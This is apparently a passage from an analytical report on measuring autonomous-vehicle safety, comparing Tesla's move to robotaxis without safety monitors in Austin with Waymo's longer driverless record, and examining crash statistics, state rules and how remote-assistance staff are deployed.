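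Counting crashes in a short test can't reliably distinguish a safe car from a very dangerous one. A system that crashed ten times as often as human drivers would have a 39% chance of covering 50,000 miles without a crash. One that killed people 1,000 times as often would have a 58% chance of covering the same distance without killing anyone. Uber's test cars had covered the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash.

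A company can't simply add the miles driven with a safety driver to those driven without one, because the driver may have prevented crashes. While a safety driver is in the car, the driver's interventions are more informative than the number of crashes. Engineers can examine each intervention afterwards and estimate whether the car would have hit something if nobody had taken over. The estimate relies on a simulation, but it is evidence of how the car drives on its own.

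The mileage rule is better at finding common problems. If a car brakes hard for no reason once every 5,000 miles, the company can expect about ten examples in 50,000 miles. California also requires companies to report hard braking, system failures and cars that get stuck. These happen often enough to reveal a bad software update long before anyone could see its effect on deaths. But 50 cars driving 100 miles a day would finish a 50,000-mile phase in ten days, possibly without encountering heavy rain.

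Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Strigini's point that Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that neither the car nor its use changes. California's requirement for further testing after certain changes partly addresses this. The safety case has to supply the rest of the argument. The 50,000 miles can show that a company is able to operate its cars on real roads and that some frequent faults are absent, but not that the cars injure or kill fewer people than human drivers do.

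### Tesla removes its monitors in Austin

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each carrying a safety monitor. By mid-February 2026 it had reported 14 crashes to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026).

Fortune (2026) calculated that Tesla's robotaxis crashed about once every 57,000 miles, based on an estimated 800,000 miles of driving. By its figures, that was about eight times as often as the average American driver, who crashes once every 500,000 miles. That comparison is probably too harsh, because Tesla has to report minor bumps that a human driver might never tell the police about. Two of its recent reports involved robotaxis backing into objects in parking lots. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that would put the human rate at one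 crash every 262,000 miles if unreported crashes were included. Tesla's rate was still more than four times that, even though a monitor was in the car for most of those miles and may have prevented other crashes.

In January 2026, Tesla started offering rides without a monitor in "a few" of its Austin cars. At first, other Teslas followed some of these cars, which moved part of the supervision from the passenger seat to a chase car. A person in a chase car could see some problems but had no steering wheel or brake pedal for the car in front. Claims Journal, which carried a longer version of the Bloomberg article, could not establish whether any of the reported crashes involved cars without monitors.

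The change was slower than the announcement suggested. In March, Electrek (2026) reported that only one car at a time was running without a monitor, in a small part of the Austin service area. In June, Electrek cited counts from Robotaxi Tracker, an independent website that relies on public data and volunteer sightings. The counts showed 31 active Tesla robotaxis across all cities in the previous week, 14 of them without a monitor.

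By August, there were signs that Tesla had removed the monitors from its regular Austin service, which Bonk (2026) reported cautiously in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*. A machine-written summary, DoNews' *特斯拉奥斯汀Robotaxi全面取消车内安全员* (2026), gives the tracker's count of 170 trips in two weeks by 54 cars, none with a monitor. Fewer than 2% of all trips would have had a monitor if those trips were a random sample, but volunteers don't choose rides at random. Part of the apparent change also came from corrections to the tracker's data.

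Tesla still used monitors in some vehicles. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) describes an August crash in Austin in which a Cybercab, Tesla's new two-seat robotaxi, had a monitor on board when it drove into a water-filled pothole. Public Cybercab rides began in September. The car has no steering wheel or pedals, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026), so even an attentive person inside could not drive it out of danger.

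Texas allowed Tesla to make these changes without the test phases that California requires. Tesla certified to Texas that its cars could drive themselves in the conditions where it used them, and the state authorised the cars. In the San Francisco Bay Area, people still drive the cars in Tesla's ride service because the company lacks the permits to carry passengers without a human driver, according to UA.News' *Tesla launches robotaxi service in San Antonio*.

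### What Tesla's record without monitors shows

In July, Tesla said its cars had driven more than 380,000 miles without monitors and without a "notable" incident (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Tesla could decide for itself which incidents were notable. In October, it published a more detailed safety report covering 3.1 million miles without a safety employee on board, 2.1 million of them in Austin. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) gives the results alongside Tesla's own estimates of what human drivers would have done over the same distance.

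| Event | Tesla's estimate for human drivers | Tesla's count for its cars | Chance of a zero count at the estimated human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash that injured someone | 9.1 | 0 | 0.01% |
| Crash that set off an airbag | 4.1 | 0 | 1.7% |
| Crash with a pedestrian or cyclist | 0.52 | 0 | 59% |

The last column is calculated from Tesla's figures. If the counts and estimates are comparable, the first two results are good evidence that the cars did better than human drivers. The result for pedestrians and cyclists means very little, because human drivers would probably have hit nobody over that distance either.

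The injury count includes only crashes in which the robotaxi made the first contact, so Tesla excluded a case in which another vehicle pushed an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and someone in the SUV went to hospital. That exclusion is reasonable when judging how well the robotaxi drives, but the comparison is unfair unless Tesla's estimate for human drivers leaves out similar crashes. Nearly nine-tenths of the miles came after the July announcement, so the report covers only a few months of larger-scale driving.

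NHTSA's crash records are less favorable, though still fairly mild. In an article written with AI, AutoGuide counts 43 reports involving Tesla robotaxis, up from 22 in July. Some of the robotaxis had monitors, and in some cases another driver hit a stopped robotaxi. The median speed before the crash was 1 mph and none of the crashes happened on a highway, so the reports are evidence about low-speed city driving and can't show how the cars would handle highways.

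The crash rate per mile is harder to track. Dividing the roughly 2.7 million miles that Tesla added between July and October by the 21 additional crash reports gives about one crash every 130,000 miles, a lower rate than Fortune's earlier estimate. But the dates don't match exactly, and the crash reports include cars with monitors while the mileage does not. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), published in a newsletter critical of Tesla, concludes from later reports that robotaxi crashes rose faster than miles driven. Tesla could settle much of this disagreement by publishing monthly mileage for each city, separated into cars with and without monitors.

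By November, Tesla had 1,507 vehicles registered for driverless use in Texas and Waymo had 1,321, according to Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). Not every registered vehicle is necessarily carrying passengers. On 2 December, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that this total may include miles with monitors, so it can't simply replace the 3.1 million in the October report.

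### Waymo's longer record

Waymo has much more experience than Tesla in operating cars without anyone in the driver's seat. When Electrek compared the two companies in March 2026, Waymo had more than 2,500 driverless cars and 127 million autonomous miles. Kothari reports that it had passed 200 million miles by August.

In one edition of its comparison with human drivers, Waymo reports that its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury, a difference of 544. This implies about 120 such crashes for Waymo and about 660 for human drivers. Another edition reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, a difference of 87, which implies about six or seven for Waymo and about 94 for human drivers. Chance could not plausibly explain differences this large. Tesla's figures for pedestrians and cyclists, by contrast, depend on an estimate that human drivers would have had about half a crash.

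The main doubt is whether the human drivers in the comparison faced similar conditions. Fortune (2026) quotes David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative as saying that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. Waymo chooses where and when its cars operate, and it produced the comparison itself. A fairly large error in the benchmark would not eliminate an 82% difference, but independent researchers would need to compare similar roads, times of day and weather to find out how much of the difference comes from better driving.

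Even Waymo can't yet prove by mileage alone that its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. If nobody had died in a crash involving one of its cars in 200 million miles, the rule of three would show only that the death rate was below 1.5 per 100 million miles. That limit is higher than the human rate of 1.09 in Kalra and Paddock's report.

A long record in other cities doesn't guarantee good results in a new one. Waymo suspended its service in San Antonio for five months after cars became stuck on flooded roads, UA.News reports. Its cars had driven many millions of miles by then, but few of those miles could have tested how they would handle floods in San Antonio.

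### The work that moves out of the car

When a company removes its safety drivers, nobody continuously watches the road ahead of each car any more. Much of the drivers' other work moves to people elsewhere.

| Work that a person in the car could do | Who does it when the car is empty |
|---|---|
| Watch the road and brake in an emergency | The car |
| Decide how to pass an unusual obstacle | The car, with advice from a remote assistant if it asks |
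| Move a car that is stuck | A remote driver, or staff who travel to the car |
| Talk to police and firefighters | Staff at a control centre |
| Record faults and near misses | The car's sensors, with engineers who examine the records |

In February 2026, Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any one time, some of them in the Philippines, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is about one assistant for every 43 cars. If all the cars were on the road, each could have at most 84 seconds of an assistant's time per hour, so the assistants aren't watching every car drive.

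A safety driver in every car would require 3,000 people on duty instead of 70 remote assistants. If one post staffed day and night requires five employees, as estimated earlier, Waymo would need about 15,000 safety drivers, compared with 350 remote assistants. The actual saving is smaller, because those 350 don't include the people who clean and charge the cars, help passengers or recover broken-down vehicles. Most of these jobs would exist with safety drivers too, but a driver could do parts of them.

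Tesla's remote staff have more direct control in some situations. Its safety report includes crashes in which a remote operator was assisting the car or had taken control of it, and Motorhead counts five interventions by remote operators in the latest NHTSA crash reports. That count does not show whether an operator caused a crash, failed to prevent it or was helping a car that another driver hit. Because of these interventions, a crash record for cars with nobody on board can still partly reflect human driving, so Tesla could not use it alone to justify removing the remote operators too.

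In California, remote drivers need a special permit, while remote assistants need only a valid driving licence, as Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. The difference makes sense because a remote driver can steer a car into someone, whereas an assistant normally gives advice and the car does the driving. But bad advice can also be dangerous, for example if an assistant tells a car that a closed road is open. Both groups must have training.

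The state also sets deadlines that an empty car can't meet without people or reliable automation elsewhere. A company must answer calls from police, firefighters and ambulance crews within 30 seconds. If local officials close off an area during an emergency, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. To meet the 30-second limit, a company needs enough staff that somebody is nearly always free. Adding a second monitor sharply cut the average wait for the delivery robots for the same reason.

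Average workload is a poor guide to staffing for a citywide emergency. Suppose a power cut darkens the traffic lights and 500 cars request help at once. Even if all 70 assistants were free and each request took a minute, the last cars would wait about seven minutes, perhaps in the path of a fire engine. A company can reduce that risk by employing more assistants, limiting the number of cars in one area or programming the cars to handle a dark junction without help. It should test its choice by simulating hundreds of simultaneous requests before it removes the people who could drive the cars out of the way.
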